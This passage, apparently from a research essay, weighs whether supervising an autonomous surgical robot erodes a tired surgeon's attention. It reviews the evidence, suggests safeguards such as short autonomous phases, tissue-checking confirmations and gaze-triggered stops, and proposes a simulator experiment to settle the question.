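Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon, for example by moving the camera or suctioning blood. Surgeons and volunteers often found the work less demanding with the robot's help, and in several studies they also finished faster. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), people controlled a robotic arm either with a joystick or by supervising it and directing it with their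 eyes, while also watching for signals. They rated the workload at 18.3 out of 100 when supervising and 32.5 with the joystick. Watching for signals also slowed them less when they were supervising, which suggests they had attention to spare.

The opposing view is that activity helps tired surgeons cope, as it seemed to do for the sleep-deprived anesthesia residents, who handled obvious problems but were slow to notice planted signals. If so, a robot that leaves tired surgeons with nothing to do takes away something that helps them cope.

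Both views predict that surgeons will report a lower workload, so workload ratings cannot show which view is right. A surgeon about to doze off would also call the job undemanding. In addition, most of the assistant robots that Colan and colleagues reviewed left the surgeon operating, rather than supervising while the robot performed a phase on its own. The opposing view assumes a kind of compensation that researchers have mostly inferred, not observed.

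The two sides are also partly describing different moments in the operation. A surgeon could miss more during the autonomous phase but do the next manual step better for having rested. Which effect matters more probably depends on how long the phase lasts and how much the surgeon has slept. The saved effort seems to matter more for a rested surgeon during a four-minute phase, while the loss of activity is the greater worry for a post-call surgeon who has to watch for half an hour.

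No experiment appears to have measured surgeons' attention while a robot worked on its own, though one could exist, since the literature is scattered across robotics, surgery and human factors. Colan and colleagues excluded 41 studies for not reporting on human factors, and the studies they kept mostly report workload, speed and comfort. More than 80% of the studies they kept used plastic models or computer simulations.

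### Which earlier findings apply

Research on other tasks is most relevant where the task resembles supervising a robot, especially in whether the person's hands are busy, how often a signal comes, and how soon a missed signal becomes obvious.

| Task | Are the hands busy? | How often do signals come? | How soon does a miss show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating, or practising on a simulator | Yes | Constantly | Often at once |
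| Psychomotor vigilance test | Barely | Every few seconds | At once |
| Mackworth's clock | No | Rarely | Not at all without feedback |
| Searching for polyps | Yes | Often at least one per few patients | Perhaps years later |
| Anesthesia during maintenance | Sometimes | Small changes often, dangerous ones rarely | Within minutes, if an alarm sounds |
| Monitoring an automated car | No | Rarely | Within seconds |
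| Supervising a waterjet or bone mill | No, apart from any pedal | Rarely, if the robot is reliable | During the phase or after it |
| Supervising a robot like SRT-H | No | Small errors perhaps often, serious ones rarely | At once for a missed grasp, possibly days later for a badly placed clip |

*The last two rows are estimates, since nobody has measured these tasks directly.*

Studies of post-call surgeons and their patients cannot show that the same surgeons would be safe supervising a robot, because those surgeons did the operating themselves. Simulator studies of dexterity are relevant to what happens when a tired surgeon takes over from the robot and has to start a difficult step without having just done the easier ones, but they do not measure how well a surgeon watches.

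The sleep-deprived anesthesia residents are the closest match to a surgeon supervising a robot, though their simulated case lasted far longer than any current autonomous phase. The evidence from real operating rooms is more reassuring. Quiet periods there did not slow clinicians' responses to planted signals, but most of those clinicians were working ordinary days.

Colonoscopy is a looser match for watching a robot operate, because the endoscopist's hands are busy. But endoscopists may come to rely on software that marks polyps, or ignore its prompts, and surgeons could easily do the same with a robot. Mackworth's results probably apply more to long phases of an operation than to short ones.

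The findings on muscle fatigue apply best to supervising a robot, since a surgeon who isn't holding instruments can rest their arms whether or not their attention suffers. Resting them could make supervision feel easier than it is.

### Keeping a supervising surgeon alert

The simplest precaution is to keep autonomous phases short. The waterjet's cutting takes only a few minutes. SRT-H pauses for people to load clips and change tools, which interrupts the watching and gives the surgeon time to check the previous step. If engineers later automate the loading, they may need to replace the lost pauses.

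A robot could also ask the surgeon for confirmation before any step it cannot undo. Before a cut, for example, the surgeon might have to point to the tube and to the clips on either side of it. This would take perhaps ten seconds and could prevent the worst errors. A yes-or-no prompt would be much less effective, because if the right answer is "yes" 999 times out of 1,000, surgeons will soon press the button by habit, and tired surgeons probably sooner. It is harder to answer by habit when the question requires looking at the tissue.

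Rest between phases might restore a surgeon's attention, as it did for Mackworth's watchers, but doing some steps by hand might work just as well. Alternating between supervising the robot and operating would break up the watching and keep the surgeon's hands in practice. Hospitals that adopt robots to save surgeons effort may be reluctant to do this, since it would save less effort.

Two people often miss the same errors, which limits the benefit of adding a second watcher. Suppose each watcher misses 20% of the robot's errors. If their misses were independent, only 4% of errors would get past both. But if half of each watcher's misses are errors that nobody could easily see, both will miss those, which are 10% of all errors, plus about another 1% by coincidence. The second watcher then cuts the misses from 20% to 11%. The benefit will be smaller still if each relies on the other to notice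 errors.

*Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, a review, gives a reason to expect this. When the surgeon controls more instruments from the console, the bedside team has less to do and can become disengaged. The surgeon at the console cannot see the patient or the robot's arms clearly. The second watcher would be most useful with a separate job, such as watching the arms and the patient while the surgeon watches the tissue. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) proposes that surgeons supervise the procedure and scrub nurses supervise assistive robots, so the nurse may have other machines to watch. Patients did slightly worse when the supervising anesthesiologist covered more rooms, which is a reason to be cautious about dividing a supervisor's attention.

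A surgeon has no time for a reaction test once something has gone wrong, so an alertness check would have to come before the autonomous phase starts or run continuously. *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a system that used brain waves and eye tracking to estimate, with 80% accuracy, when the surgeon was under heavy mental load, and triggered a suction robot at those moments. A supervising surgeon is more likely to have too little mental load. A detector with 80% accuracy would also raise too many alarms. If it wrongly flagged an alert surgeon one time in five and checked once a minute, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten minutes would be about 89%.

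It is also unclear what to do when a surgeon fails the check. Replacing the surgeon requires a handover. If no replacement is available and activity keeps tired surgeons alert, the safest choice might be to turn off the automation and let the surgeon operate.

Checking where the surgeon is looking is simpler than estimating alertness. *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024) describes a spine-drilling robot that shares control with the surgeon based on their visual attention. The researchers measured how much the drill moved while participants were distracted with mental arithmetic. Shared control was safer by their measures than full control by either the robot or the person. Only three people took part, and gaze is an imperfect sign of attention. Even so, a robot that stops when the surgeon looks away would prevent one obvious kind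 of failure with little downside.

Warnings through touch may also help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people who supervised self-driving ground vehicles and drones rated their situation awareness higher when warnings came by touch, with or without a visual signal, than when they were only visual. Their workload did not rise. These self-ratings don't show whether people reacted better. A vibrating handle or armrest would be easy to try on a surgical console, and it would reach a surgeon who was looking at the wrong part of the screen.

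Besides these measures, which all require the surgeon to notice more, engineers can reduce how much the surgeon needs to notice. In a commentary published with the article on surgical teams, Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins recommends using models of the individual patient to keep the robot within protective boundaries. A boundary around the bile duct would work even if the surgeon were not paying attention, much as an oximeter's alarm sounds whether or not anyone is watching the number. It would fail if the model put the duct in the wrong place, so the surgeon would still have to check the duct's position in the model before the robot started.

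Patients seem to assume that the surgeon will be paying attention. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all the participants expected the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot operated, and some raised the risk of relying on the robot too much. Requiring the surgeon to stay in the room would ensure physical presence, but not that the surgeon was watching closely enough to intervene.

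### An experiment that could settle the question

Patient records are unlikely to show which view is right. Suppose a robot makes a serious error in one operation in 100, and that a rested supervisor misses 5% of these errors and a post-call supervisor misses 20%. Patients would come to harm in one operation in 2,000 with the rested surgeon and one in 500 with the post-call surgeon. Detecting this fourfold difference with 80% power would take about 8,700 operations in each group.

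A simulator study with planted problems could be much smaller. Each surgeon would come four times in random order, twice after a normal night's sleep and twice after a night on call. In each condition, the surgeon would perform a 40-minute phase by hand on one visit and supervise a robot doing the same phase on the other. Everyone would first practise until their scores stopped improving. At unpredictable moments, a vessel at the edge of the view would start to bleed slowly. The planted problem has to be the same in both kinds of session, so it can't be a robot's mistake, which would have no equivalent when the surgeon operates by hand. Each session would end with a difficult manual step, such as repairing a torn vessel, which raters would score from video without knowing what the surgeon had done before it.

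If autonomy preserves attention, surgeons should do the final step better after supervising than after operating, especially when they are short of sleep, and should notice the bleeding at least as often. If it removes the activity that keeps tired surgeons alert, they should miss more of the bleeding while supervising, mainly after a night on call and late in the phase. Surgeons could also do the final step better but miss more of the bleeding. The trial would then show how large each effect was and when in the phase surgeons began to miss bleeding, which hospitals would need to know to limit the length of the phase.

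The bleeding must be rare because frequent episodes would keep the surgeons alert, but with two episodes per session, each surgeon provides little data. Suppose rested surgeons promptly notice 90% of the episodes whether they operate or watch, while post-call surgeons promptly notice 85% when operating and 70% when watching. Showing that sleep loss widens the gap between operating and watching would take about 180 episodes in each of the four conditions. That means 90 surgeons, if each completes all four conditions and episodes with the same surgeon are treated as independent. This would be a large simulator study, but the American study with sleep trackers recruited more than twice as many surgeons.

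A later version could add planted robot errors, such as a clip on the wrong tube, to test takeovers directly. It could also compare an uninterrupted 40-minute phase with the same phase interrupted by pauses or by confirmations that make the surgeon look at the tissue.

Hospitals that already use these robots could collect useful data more cheaply. If the machines record each pause and stop, researchers could compare how often and how quickly the same surgeon intervenes after a night on call and on other days. A surgeon who stops the robot less often when tired might simply have had easier cases, so the records could not establish whether fatigue was the cause. They would at least show how often supervisors have to act, which researchers need to know to make the simulator experiment realistic.
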